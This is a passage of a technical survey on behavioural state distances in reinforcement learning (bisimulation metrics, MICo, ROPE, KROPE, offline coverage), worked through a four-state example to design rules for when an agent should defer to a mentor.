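This is an average over actions of the quantity whose maximum is d~(x, y), so it can't exceed d~(x, y). Therefore |V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ d~(x, y) for such policies, which include all three policies of the four-state problem. The proof still works if the probabilities change from one step to the next, so it also covers any plan the agent fixes in advance, such as waiting twice and then pressing.

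Most useful policies respond to the state, though. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in any two states, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then

|V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ d~(x, y) + δ / (1 − γ)²

To see this, let m be the largest amount by which the gap in value between two states exceeds d~. If the agent used x's action probabilities in both states for one step, the gap between x and y would be at most d~(x, y) + γm. Restoring y's own probabilities moves at most δ of the probability between actions whose values differ by at most 1 / (1 − γ), so it adds at most δ / (1 − γ) to the gap. Therefore m ≤ γm + δ / (1 − γ), and solving for m gives the extra term, δ / (1 − γ)².

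With γ = 0.9, the extra term is 100δ, which makes the bound useless once δ reaches 0.1. The optimal policy for the four-state problem presses in s and waits in t, so its δ is 1. Requiring only that the policy change gradually from state to state doesn't avoid this problem. Le Lan and colleagues show that if the state space is connected and the actions are discrete, a deterministic policy that varies continuously must choose the same action everywhere.

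### Matching actions by their effects

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, compare actions by their effects instead of their labels. Their lax bisimulation metric starts from the cost of matching action a in x with action b in y:

cost(x, a; y, b) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · W(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, b))

For each action in x, we find the cheapest match in y, and then take the action whose best match is worst. We do the same starting from y and keep the larger result:

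d_lax(x, y) = max { max_a min_b cost(x, a; y, b), max_b min_a cost(x, a; y, b) }

The Wasserstein distance W now uses d_lax as the distance between next states. The closest match for pressing in s is waiting in t. Pressing leads to G and waiting leads back to t. G and t are 9.5 apart, so this match gives 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, while matching the two presses would give 9. The lax distance between s and t is therefore 8.55, only slightly below d~.

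The difference is much larger when two states offer the same choices under different labels. In Castro's example, where the best action is a in one state and b in the other, d~ is 10K but the lax distance is 0. Taylor and colleagues prove that in general

|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d_lax(x, y) ≤ d~(x, y)

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the lax metric with a cross-shaped world that has a central cell and four arms of six cells each. The agent gets a reward of 1 in the centre and moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Going south at the end of the northern arm is equivalent to going north at the end of the southern arm, yet no two of the 25 cells are bisimilar. When they grouped the cells with the lax metric, the number of groups quickly fell to 6 or 7 as they allowed larger errors. The natural number is 7, with one group for the centre and one for each distance from it. The ordinary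 metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although these can behave quite differently.

An agent that knows the northern arm could therefore reach the reward in the southern arm without a mentor, but only if it reverses north and south. If it takes the same actions as before, it walks away from the reward. So to act without help, the agent needs the translation between actions as well as the lax distance.

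With the translation, the guarantee is quite broad. Suppose we group the states, choose a representative for each group, and translate every action of the representative into its match in each other member. Any policy for the grouped problem then becomes a policy for the original one. Taylor and colleagues prove that its values in the two problems differ by at most

m + γM / (1 − γ)

where m is twice the largest distance between the representative and a member of the group, and M is the largest m of any group. If no state is more than 0.1 from its representative and γ = 0.9, the difference is at most 0.2 + 9 × 0.2 = 2. This covers every policy that the agent could choose for the groups, whether or not it is optimal.

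But an agent has to know what an action does to find its match, so it can't tell which action in s resembles one it has never tried in t. The metric also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every action in one state with every action in the other. With 100 states and 10 actions, a round takes about 10¹² operations, ten times as many as for d~.

Matching does not remove the worst case either. The states u and v are still 9.5 apart, although their optimal values are 10 and 9.5, because waiting in v gives zero reward forever and no action in u has a similar effect.

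### The largest difference over all policies

If we want a distance that covers every policy, we can put all of them into the definition. Le Lan and colleagues define

d_∀(x, y) = max over policies π and actions a of |Q^π(x, a) − Q^π(y, a)|

This distance is recommended for cases where we don't know which policies an agent will pass through as it improves. By definition, the action values of any policy differ between two states by no more than the distance, so every Q^π is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1.

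They compare distances by the functions each one controls in this sense, and find that d~ controls Q*, while the lax metric controls only V*. Contrary to what they state, d^π does not control Q^π for actions that π never takes. If π always waits, for example, d^π(s, t) is 0, although pressing is worth 9.5 in s and 0.5 in t.

Taking the maximum over all policies gives a distance of 4.05 between s and the exact copy of it that we added earlier, even though they are identical and d~ puts them at distance 0. This is because one of the policies in the maximum waits in s and presses in the copy. If the agent first waits once and then follows this policy, it gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 from s and 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.05 from the copy.

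This distance still doesn't bound every difference in value. Under the same policy, the values of s and the copy are 5 and 9.5, a difference of 4.5. The definition misses differences in the first action because it holds that action fixed and lets behaviour differ only afterwards. We could cover them by using V^π instead of Q^π in the maximum, which would make the distance between the copies 4.5. But that is the gap between the best and the worst that an agent can do in s, so it measures how much the choice of action matters there and doesn't give us a reason to call the copy unfamiliar.

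Computing d_∀ is also hard. In a finite problem, the maximum occurs at one of a finite set of policies, but a problem with 200 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, deterministic policies. Le Lan and colleagues list the computation as possibly NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. They took the maximum over 50 sampled policies. This can be lower than the true maximum but not higher, so the approximation loses the guarantee that motivated the definition.

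A much cheaper option in the same family uses only the optimal action values:

d*(x, y) = max over actions a of |Q*(x, a) − Q*(y, a)|

The distance based on Q* is 9 between s and t and 0 between the two copies. Between u and v it is 1.45, compared with 10 for d~, because it allows only one bad action before optimal behaviour resumes. But an agent that knows Q* has already solved the problem and doesn't need a mentor. An agent that uses its own estimate of Q* gets the distance wrong wherever the estimate is wrong. For example, if it estimates the value of pressing in t as 9.5, s and t look much closer than they are.

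### The conservative state discrepancy

Liao and colleagues, who object that policy-dependent distances inherit the faults of a poor policy, wanted an alternative that an agent could learn from experience. Their conservative state discrepancy combines the worst case of d~ with the independent pairing of MICo. It has one part for state-action pairs and one for states:

D((x, a), (y, b)) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · E[D(x′, y′)]

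D(x, y) = max over actions a of D((x, a), (y, a))

Here x′ and y′ are independent draws of the next states, and the maximum is over actions, with the agent taking the same action in both states. When transitions are deterministic, D(x, y) is the largest discounted total of reward gaps that any shared sequence of actions can produce. It then equals d~, so it is 9 for s and t.

MICo is the value function of a process in which two runs follow π side by side. The conservative discrepancy is the optimal value function of a similar process, in which a single controller picks actions to make the rewards of the two runs as different as possible. Q-learning is the standard way to learn optimal action values from observed steps, and it applies here with pairs in place of single states. Given a step from x to x′ with action a and reward r, and another from y to y′ with action b and reward q, the agent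 updates

D((x, a), (y, b)) ← (1 − α) · D((x, a), (y, b)) + α · ( |r − q| + γ · max_c D((x′, c), (y′, c)) )

Liao and colleagues call this Q²-learning. The update does not use the current policy, so the steps may come from any behaviour policy. Q²-learning solves the problem of the replay buffer in which only 1 in 101 records for s and t was a press. MICo averages over those records and gives 0.82, whereas Q²-learning takes a maximum, so even a rare press counts in full and the estimate approaches 9. Rewards may also depend on the action, which the convergence proof for MICo does not allow. Random rewards still inflate the estimate, as they do for MICo.

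The buffer must still contain some presses in both states, as it must for Castro's sampling method.

The guarantee for optimal values is slightly more general than the one for d~, because it can compare different actions:

|Q*(x, a) − Q*(y, b)| ≤ D((x, a), (y, b))

The discrepancy is also never smaller than d~, for the same reason that U^π is never smaller than d^π. It therefore bounds value differences for the same policies as d~, including policies whose action probabilities are the same in every state.

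Two weaknesses of MICo become less serious. The distances no longer collapse when the current policy earns the same reward everywhere, because the controller searches for actions that reveal a difference. A random policy also no longer makes a state's distance from itself positive. At ε = 0.1, the MICo distance from s to itself was 1.57, whereas D(s, s) is 0 for any ε. Random transitions can still produce a positive self-distance, and Liao and colleagues prove that D is a pseudometric only for deterministic transitions.

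They also consider a version that lets the controller choose different actions in the two states, and reject it because its bounds are looser. But only this version covers every policy. Under any π, the gap in value between x and y is an average over pairs of actions, one chosen in each state, and an average can't exceed the maximum over all such pairs. However, this version puts s at a distance of 4.5 from itself, since the controller can wait in one run and press in the other. An agent with a threshold below 4.5 would ask for help in s no matter how well it knew the state.

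The table shows how these distances treat three pairs of states:

| Distance | s and t | u and v | s and its exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in optimal value, for comparison | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bisimulation metric d~ | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Lax bisimulation metric | 8.55 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Optimal action values, d* | 9 | 1.45 | 0 |
| All policies, d_∀ | 9 | 10 | 4.05 |
| Conservative state discrepancy | 9 | 10 | 0 |
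| Conservative version with separate actions | 9 | 10 | 4.5 |

### Learning the discrepancy from images

With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an agent can't try every action to find the one that makes two states differ most. Liao and colleagues therefore train two networks. One maps each state-action pair to a vector, and the distance between two vectors measures the discrepancy between their pairs. The other takes two states and proposes the shared action that should maximize this discrepancy. If the second network misses that action, the estimate can be too small, making the states look more similar than they are even though the distance is meant to be cautious.

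They added this method to soft actor-critic and tested it on the eight image-based control tasks on which MICo had brought no clear improvement. Each task was run with the simulator's own clean background and with a cluttered one. Agents trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds per task, giving 80 runs per background. The cluttered background showed frames from several randomly chosen videos, which made it harder than the single video used in earlier work.

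Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the comparison used the average of the middle half of the runs. Q²-learning learned fastest and finished highest on both backgrounds, with a clear lead on the clean one and a smaller lead on the cluttered one. No method's average rose much above 0.6 on clean backgrounds or 0.2 on cluttered ones, and clutter remained a serious problem for all of them. One of the agents based on d^π came close to a perfect score on a task where it had to spin an object with a finger, but did badly on many others. Liao and colleagues attribute this unevenness to the distance's dependence on the policy.

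Liao and colleagues ran two further tests, on clean backgrounds only, to see which part of the method mattered. A version of MICo for state-action pairs did little better than ordinary MICo, so comparing pairs was not enough by itself. Training the encoder through the action-proposing network, which compares states alone, gave poor results even though the distance was still independent of the policy. They conclude that the method needs both state-action comparisons and policy independence. This is plausible, but the second test also changed the encoder's training objective. The action-proposing network is trained to make the distance between two states as large as possible, while the other network is trained to make it accurate. The poor results may therefore reflect a bad training signal as much as the lack of state-action comparisons.

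### Is the worst case too cautious?

The usual complaint about d~ is that almost everything counts as new under it. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often call it pessimistic for this reason, and Castro points out that it can be arbitrarily large for two states with the same optimal value, as in his example with the reward K.

For an agent that copies actions, however, this is a poor example of excessive caution. A large distance is appropriate because the best action in one state is the wrong one in the other, and an agent that keeps copying it could lose the full 10K.

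A better example uses an action that no competent agent would take in either state. Suppose waiting in p or q gives a reward of 1 at every step. Pressing gives no reward in either state, but it leads from p to H and from q to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. Waiting is best in both states, and both have an optimal value of 10. Yet d~ between them is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because pressing has a value of 0 in p and 4.5 in q. The lax metric also gives 4.5. With a threshold of 1, an agent that knew p would ask for help in q, even though the states differ only in what happens after an action it should not take in either.

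Le Lan and colleagues measured how much this matters on 100 randomly generated problems with 200 states and 5 actions each. They treated some states as known and gave every other state the value of its nearest known neighbour, the same kind of lookup used to compute a familiarity score. The lax metric had the lowest error for optimal values, well below that of d*, and d~ did worse than both. The lax metric failed for optimal action values, as expected of a distance that ignores labels. d* did best for action values, and even the version of d_∀ with 50 sampled policies beat d~.

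These results support the complaint, but they come from problems that lack the symmetries and repeated situations common in real tasks. They also measure average error, which is weak evidence for a deference rule, as it was for the reduced MICo distance.

Liao and colleagues reply that the evidence against pessimism comes from transferring policies between problems, and that nobody had shown pessimism to harm an agent that learns as it acts. Their own scores suggest that it need not. A more direct reply is that safety requires considering the worst case, which even Castro accepts. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* lists safe reinforcement learning among the existing uses of d~. A needless question takes some of the mentor's time, while a wrong press in t loses the agent 4.5 and can't be undone.

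That reply is weaker if nearly every state scores above the threshold, because the agent then asks nearly everywhere and the score no longer helps the mentor decide where to spend time. The caution also applies only to the exact distance, since an estimate of d~(s, t) can stay at 0 if the agent has never pressed in t.

The last table compares the options, with the policy-dependent distances in the first row:

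| Distance | Policies covered | What the agent must know | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^π and U^π | The evaluated policy π | What happens under π | False familiarity when the agent departs from π |
| d~ | The optimal policy, and policies with the same action probabilities in every state | The effects of every action in both states | False novelty because of actions the agent would not take |
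| Lax bisimulation metric | The optimal policy, and others if the agent translates its actions | The effects of every action, and which actions match | A wrong action when the agent copies the label |
| d* | The optimal policy, after any shared first action | The optimal action values | Wrong wherever the estimated values are wrong |
| d_∀ | Every policy, after a shared first action | The action values of a huge number of policies | False novelty between identical states, or too low a distance when sampled |
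| Conservative state discrepancy | The same as d~ | Observed steps for every action in both states | The same as d~, plus a positive self-distance when transitions are random |
| Conservative version with separate actions | Every policy | Observed steps for every action in both states | False novelty even in well-known states |

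## Distances between state-action pairs and untried actions

A familiarity score for states alone can't distinguish waiting in a well-known state from pressing there for the first time. A distance between state-action pairs can. It compares the rewards of the two pairs and then what follows:

d((x, a), (y, b)) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · (expected distance between the next pairs)

This puts (s, press) and (t, press) 9 apart. The formula can also compare two actions in the same state. If the agent always waits after its first action, (s, press) and (s, wait) are 4.5 apart, because one leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0.5. If the agent's data contained only (s, wait), waiting in s would then score 0 and pressing there would score 4.5.

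Calculating these numbers requires knowing where pressing leads. The agent doesn't know this for an action it hasn't tried, so it can't calculate the pair distance, even though that distance is the right definition of familiarity.

### A bonus for staying near the data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything for itself. If it overestimates the value of an untried action, no experience will correct the mistake. Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, use a pair distance to keep the agent near actions it has data for. For deterministic problems, they define

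d((x, a), (y, b)) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · (average over actions c of d((x′, c), (y′, c)))

where x′ and y′ are the next states. After the first action, both runs take the same random actions, each equally likely. Dadashi and colleagues preferred this average to the maximum in d~, partly because a maximum can make a neural network unstable.

The average makes the distance independent of the agent's policy, but it gives little weight to precise sequences of actions. Suppose there are ten actions, and one sequence of five leads to G from one state and to H from another, while every other sequence has the same result from both. For a policy that follows the sequence, the two states differ in value by 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9. The distance between the state-action pairs that begin the sequence is only 0.0006, because random actions complete the other four steps with probability 1 in 10,000.

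The score of a pair is its distance to the nearest pair in the dataset, and Dadashi and colleagues turn it into a lookup bonus:

bonus(x, a) = Q(x, a) · exp(−β · score(x, a))

Q is the agent's current estimate of the action value, and β sets how quickly the bonus decreases with distance. The agent chooses actions that maximise Q plus a multiple of the bonus, and also adds the bonus to the targets from which it learns Q. To save time, it searches only the recorded actions of the 50 nearest states.

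The rule for later actions affects the score more than one might expect. These are the exact distances from (t, press) to two other pairs under three rules:

| Actions after the first | Distance to (s, press) | Distance to (t, wait) |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 9 | 4.5 |
| Random, the same in both runs | 9 | 0.82 |
| Always press | 9 | 0.45 |

If the agent will press soon anyway, waiting once first makes little difference. So with (t, wait) in the data, pressing in t scores only 0.82 under the distance of Dadashi and colleagues, and an agent with a threshold of 1 would not defer. The distance is correct, since the two pairs have similar values when random actions follow. But an agent with a record of one wait in t doesn't necessarily know what waiting there is worth if it presses later.

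The bonus has the same weakness. Suppose the agent wrongly estimates that pressing in t is worth 9.5, as it is in s, and correctly estimates that waiting is worth 5. Dadashi and colleagues used β = 0.5 and a bonus multiplier of 5 for walking robots. With these settings, pressing gets a total of 41 and waiting gets 30, so the agent presses. With the score of 4.5 from the first row, pressing would get only 14.5.

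An agent can avoid the problem by comparing a pair only with other pairs that have the same action, which gives 9 under all three rules. It can also keep its old policy for the later actions, as policy iteration does when it evaluates a new action.

Dadashi and colleagues tested the bonus on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated robots, with ten training runs per dataset. The table gives average scores, where about 100 corresponds to an expert:

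| Method | Walking, 12 datasets | Hand manipulation, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| Bonus with Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Bonus with learned distance | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best competitor | 52.3 | 40.3 |

Staying near the data clearly helped, but an ordinary Euclidean distance gave nearly all of the gain. Dadashi and colleagues expect a learned distance to matter more for images, which they did not test. They also caution that a learned distance may merge different state-action pairs when rewards are rare or the data cover little of the problem. In their test maze, states far from the reward tended to end up close together under the learned distance.

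### ROPE and the choice of policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform from data that other policies collected. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, designed a pair distance for this task, called ROPE:

d((x, a), (y, b)) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · E[d((x′, a′), (y′, b′))]

The next states x′ and y′ come from the recorded transitions, but the next actions a′ and b′ are drawn independently from the evaluated policy π. The behaviour policy that collected the data doesn't appear in the formula. The repaired distance g that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 satisfies the same equation, with the agent's current policy as π.

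This makes it easy to switch to a new policy. In the replay buffer with few presses, MICo gave a distance of 0.82 instead of 9 because it averaged over all the records. ROPE keeps presses separate from waits, so each recorded pair of presses trains the estimate for (s, press) and (t, press). That estimate tends to 9 however many waits the buffer contains, though learning is slower when presses are rare.

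The main guarantee is a bound on action values:

|Q^π(x, a) − Q^π(y, b)| ≤ d((x, a), (y, b))

The proof is the same as for MICo, with state-action pairs in place of states. If we group pairs within a distance ε of a centre and treat each group as a single pair, the error in the action values is therefore at most 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 2 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Like MICo, ROPE can give a pair a positive distance to itself when the policy or the transitions are random.

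Pavse and Hanna compared ROPE with distances based on other policies in a 3-by-3 grid, where the evaluated policy heads for one corner and the behaviour policy moves at random. For each distance, they grouped the state-action pairs that were at distance zero from each other. The ROPE groups exactly matched the true action values of the evaluated policy. The groups from a MICo-style distance for the behaviour policy did not match them, and neither did those from the random-action distance of Dadashi and colleagues. ROPE's exact match is partly luck, because the bound ensures that pairs at distance zero have equal values, but pairs with equal values can still be a positive distance apart.

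On D4RL, they used ROPE to train an encoder for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that learns the action values of a given policy from recorded transitions. Without the encoder, the method diverged on six of nine datasets. The table gives the relative errors with ROPE, where guessing the value of a random policy would score 1:

| Robot | Data from a random policy | Data from a mediocre policy | Half mediocre, half from the evaluated policy |
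|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.990 | 0.247 | 0.078 |
| Walker2D | 0.879 | 0.462 | 0.252 |
| Hopper | 0.680 | 0.208 | 0.192 |

The distance was defined for the right policy in all nine cases, but the estimates were poor when the data came from random behaviour. For HalfCheetah, the error was larger than without ROPE (0.807). Pavse and Hanna point to the lack of variety in the rewards, which can make the distances collapse. Random data also contain few of the situations that a skilled policy reaches, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

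### KROPE and stability

The divergence in those experiments is a known danger when an agent learns from other policies' data, uses its own predictions as targets and approximates values with a network. Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, asked whether behavioural distances can prevent it. Their method, KROPE, replaces the distance with a kernel, a measure of similarity that is larger for pairs that are more alike:

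k((x, a), (y, b)) = 1 − |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| / (R_max − R_min) + γ · E[k((x′, a′), (y′, b′))]

The next actions again come from the evaluated policy. KROPE trains the embeddings so that the dot product of two embeddings equals the kernel. The corresponding distance between pairs p and q is k(p, p) + k(q, q) − 2k(p, q). For (s, press) and (t, press), the kernel is 1 and each pair's kernel with itself is 10, so the distance is 18, twice the ROPE distance. In general, the distance is twice the ROPE distance between p and q, minus the ROPE distance from each pair to itself. This is double the reduced MICo distance, applied to pairs. It shares the drawback that the bound on action values needs an extra constant when outcomes are random.

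The stability result is about least-squares policy evaluation, which estimates action values as a linear function of the embeddings. It repeatedly fits that function's weights to the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state-action pair. Pavse and colleagues prove that this procedure always converges if the embeddings satisfy the kernel equation exactly.

We can see why by writing the embeddings as the rows of a matrix Φ and the expected next embeddings as the rows of PΦ. The kernel equation then becomes

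ΦΦᵀ = K + γ · (PΦ)(PΦ)ᵀ

where K contains the reward similarities. K has no negative eigenvalues, so the next embeddings must be a linear transformation of the current ones that stretches no vector by more than 1/√γ. Each update multiplies the error in the weights by γ times this transformation, which shrinks it by a factor of at least √γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls by at least 5% per update.

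In practice, the network satisfies the equation only approximately, and its training can diverge. Pavse and colleagues tested KROPE on 13 datasets and report low, stable errors on ten and divergence on three. ROPE did much better on one of those three, with an error of 0.1.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a correct result for an untried action. Both ROPE and KROPE assume that every state-action pair the evaluated policy might choose has some chance of appearing in the data. This assumption fails when an agent that has never pressed in t evaluates a policy of always pressing.

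### What a new policy needs from old data

The four-state problem has eight state-action pairs. An agent with records of all eight can compute the distances for any policy without taking another step. If only the record for (t, press) is missing, the agent doesn't know the reward or the next state for pressing in t. Changing the policy doesn't provide them, because the policy only determines which next actions the formula compares.

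A new policy can even make the agent less certain about pairs it has recorded. Under always wait, (s, wait) and (t, wait) are at distance 0, and the agent can calculate this from its records of waiting. Under always press, the distance is

d((s, wait), (t, wait)) = 0 + 0.9 · d((s, press), (t, press))

This is 8.1 if pressing in t leads to H and 0 if it leads to G. A neural network will still return a number for the unknown distance on the right, but it hasn't been trained on any record of pressing in t. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that their method also uses estimates for pairs that may not be in the dataset. They think these estimates are unlikely to diverge, because training minimises a positive quantity. That may be reassuring about stability, but a stable estimate can still be too small, which is the dangerous error for deference.

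Offline learning theory confirms that this problem is not specific to distances. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves that if a dataset lacks the useful transitions, every algorithm has some decision problem on which it is likely to guess badly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the data miss part of what the optimal policy does, improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

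A weaker guarantee is still possible. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data cover every policy the agent might consider, from single-policy coverage, where the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as any policy that the data cover well. An agent that has only waited in t can therefore secure the 5 from waiting there, but its data don't show whether pressing would be better.

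### Missing transitions and the expectile operator

Even a record of pressing in t may not be enough to get the distances right. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined why behavioural distances that work when an agent can gather new data often do badly on fixed datasets, in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Training reduces the residual, which is the gap between the two sides of the distance equation. The distances are correct if the residual is zero for all pairs of states that the policy visits, but on an incomplete dataset they can be wrong even when the residual is zero everywhere in the data.

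The example has two transitions, both with zero reward, and no data about what happens afterwards. If the network puts the two next states C/γ apart and the two starting states C apart, the equation holds exactly for any C. The true distance is 0, so the error is C.

The network can also underestimate a distance. Suppose the agent has pressed once in s and once in t, and the recordings stopped on arrival in G and H, respectively. The rewards for pressing are equal, so a network that puts G and H at distance 0 and the two presses at distance 0 has no residual, even though the true distance between the presses is 9.

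Zang and colleagues propose replacing the average in the training target with an expectile, a lopsided average that weights errors by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. If one target in ten is 9 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.9, while the expectile is 1.9 for τ = 0.7 and 8.3 for τ = 0.99.

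They prove that in deterministic problems, as τ approaches 1, the distance approaches a maximum over the actions that the data contain for each state. This is the version of the conservative discrepancy with separate actions, restricted to recorded actions. Restricting it in this way keeps untried actions out of the calculation, so their invented values can't distort the result. But it can't reveal what those actions would do:

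- If the agent has never pressed anywhere, the limit for s and t is 0, as it was for d^π.
- If it has pressed in s but not in t, the limit is 4.5. The limit between s and itself is also 4.5, so the number says nothing about t.

The expectile doesn't fix the two-transition example either, because the residual there is zero and a zero residual has no penalty for any τ. The network still has to supply the distance between two next states for which there are no data.

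Zang and colleagues used τ = 0.6 or 0.7 in their experiments, which makes the expectile much closer to an average than to a maximum. On eight image-based datasets, the expectile raised MICo's total score from 2,715 to 3,253, with half of the gain coming from one dataset. It raised SimSR's total from 3,507 to 4,043, the highest of the methods compared. For SimSR, they also scaled the rewards by 1 − γ, because its distance between embeddings has a fixed maximum and unscaled targets can exceed it. In a separate test on robot measurements, SimSR almost failed without this scaling, so only part of its improvement is due to the expectile. The results suggest that the expectile is useful for learning from limited data, but Zang and colleagues did not test whether it detects gaps in the data.

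### The wrong policy or missing data

An agent can therefore be wrong about the familiarity of pressing in t for two separate reasons. It may have computed the distance for the wrong policy, or it may lack the data to estimate the right one. The state distance under always wait is 0 in both cases:

| | The agent has pressed in s and t and knows G and H | The agent has never pressed in t |
|---|---|---|
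| Distance between s and t under always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Distance under always press | 9 | 0 or 9, depending on where pressing leads |
| What would help | Recomputing the distance | Asking the mentor, new data or an added assumption |

More data from the old policy doesn't fix the first problem, because the distance stays at 0 however many more times the agent waits. The second problem remains even with a better formula. To find out which problem it has, the agent can recompute the distance for the candidate policy and check whether it has records for every state-action pair the calculation uses. It has to check the records because a network outputs a number whether or not they exist.

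Recent research has made more progress on computing the right distance or value than on handling missing data. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) estimate distances based on the best coupling from sampled transitions in *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, whereas earlier methods with guarantees needed the transition probabilities. They write the definition as a linear programme, solve it in small steps as samples arrive, and prove how many samples are enough. An agent could use this method to estimate d^π for a new policy, provided it can sample transitions under that policy.

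*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) studies a value network that takes the policy itself as an input, so that one network can evaluate many policies. The paper's guarantee requires data only in the feature directions that matter for the policy being evaluated. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the coverage measure is the sum, over all pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. This sum is infinite if the policy visits a pair with no data, which would be a clear signal to defer.

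With learned features, the signal can disappear, because if an encoder maps (s, press) and (t, press) to the same vector, every press in s also counts as data about t. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang, 2026) derives error bounds for linear features that also take into account how the features change from step to step. But the bounds assume that the true values are a linear function of the features. The two presses have different values, 9.5 and 0.5, so this assumption fails when they share a vector, and the bounds don't apply.

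How quickly the estimates get worse depends on how much relevant data remains. In one test, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) mixed data from the policy being evaluated with data from a very different policy. Most methods became less accurate as the share of data from the evaluated policy fell towards zero.

Other offline methods limit the agent to actions near recorded ones, but differ in which states' recorded actions they use. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) allows actions close to one recorded in the same state. This suits continuous actions such as motor forces, as long as small changes in force have small effects. If the only actions are waiting and pressing, and the neighbourhood is small enough, an agent that has never pressed in t is only allowed to wait there.

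*Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) instead uses the actions taken in the nearest states in the dataset, because states rarely repeat exactly in continuous control. If s is among the nearest neighbours of t, the presses recorded in s make pressing in t look familiar. The test for untried actions therefore depends on a state distance. Under d^π for the always-wait policy, the distance between s and t is 0.

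*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) measures Euclidean distance between whole state-action pairs and lowers the reward of pairs that are far from their ten nearest neighbours. On one robot dataset, the average score over five runs rose from 80 to 99, but the unmodified method's scores had a standard deviation of 22. There was no clear difference on two other datasets. The method computes its penalties in advance for the pairs in the dataset, so it discourages rare actions but never scores actions that are absent from the dataset.

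## Using these distances to decide when to ask for help

An agent can turn any of these distances into a deference rule by comparing a score with a threshold. The rules differ mainly in the policy used to compute the score. Suppose the agent in the four-state problem knows s, has just arrived in t, and has always waited so far. It defers whenever the score of t exceeds τ = 1. The mentor knows the problem, so it presses in s and waits in t.

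### Comparing the rules in state t

| Policy behind the score | Score of t | Decision | What the agent must know about t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, always wait | 0 | Act | Where waiting leads |
| Candidate policy that presses 1% of the time | 0.83 | Act | Where waiting and pressing lead |
| Candidate policy that always presses | 9 | Defer | Where pressing leads |
| Mentor's policy | 4.5 | Defer | What the mentor does there, and where that leads |
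| Worst case over actions, d~ | 9 | Defer | Where waiting and pressing lead |

The 0.83 comes from the earlier formula for the distance between s and t. The 4.5 arises because the mentor's press in s leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while waiting in t continues to give 0.5.

An agent that is about to press in t should ask first, so the rule based on the current policy fails. The 1% candidate only delays the same failure, because the agent will press eventually.

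Now suppose the agent intends to keep waiting in t. The mentor would do the same, so the agent doesn't need to ask. The candidate policy is now "always wait", so its score is 0 and the agent acts without asking. If the score is computed from d~ or the mentor's policy instead, the agent still asks. If the candidate policy always takes the same action, the rule based on it gives the right decision in both cases.

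Scoring by the mentor's policy can also make an agent act when it should defer, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose we add a state w where the two actions have swapped roles, so waiting gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to G, while pressing gives 0.5 and leads to H. The mentor presses in s and waits in w, and collects the same rewards from both, so the distance between them is 0. An agent that knows s would treat w as familiar, press there too, and get a return of 0.5 instead of 9.5. Under the always-press candidate, the distance between s and w is 9, so the agent defers.

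### When the outcome is missing

Every score in the table except the always-wait score depends on something the agent may not know. For example, an agent that has never pressed in t cannot calculate the 0.83 or either of the 9s.

The agent could use the largest distance that fits its data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the distance between s and t under the always-press candidate could be anywhere from 0 to 9.5, depending on what pressing in t does, so a cautious agent asks for help. For the 1% candidate, the earlier limit on the change in distance is 1.83, which is also above the threshold of 1. But the limit falls below 1 if the agent presses less than about once in 190 steps. The agent would then act without asking, and would eventually press without knowing the result.

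So a missing outcome should be reason enough to defer, whatever the score. With four states, the agent can easily check whether it has a record of pressing in t. With camera images, almost every state is new, so the agent would almost never find a record for the exact state. It then has to accept records from nearby states, which requires a distance that defines "nearby".

That distance has to compare descriptions of states, and using it means assuming that similar descriptions mean similar outcomes. The distance d^π for the always-wait policy won't work because it would count every press in s as a press in t, and a distance that requires the missing outcome can't be computed. A behavioural distance can improve the decision once outcomes are known, but it can't supply the assumption about descriptions.

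### Choosing the action before scoring it

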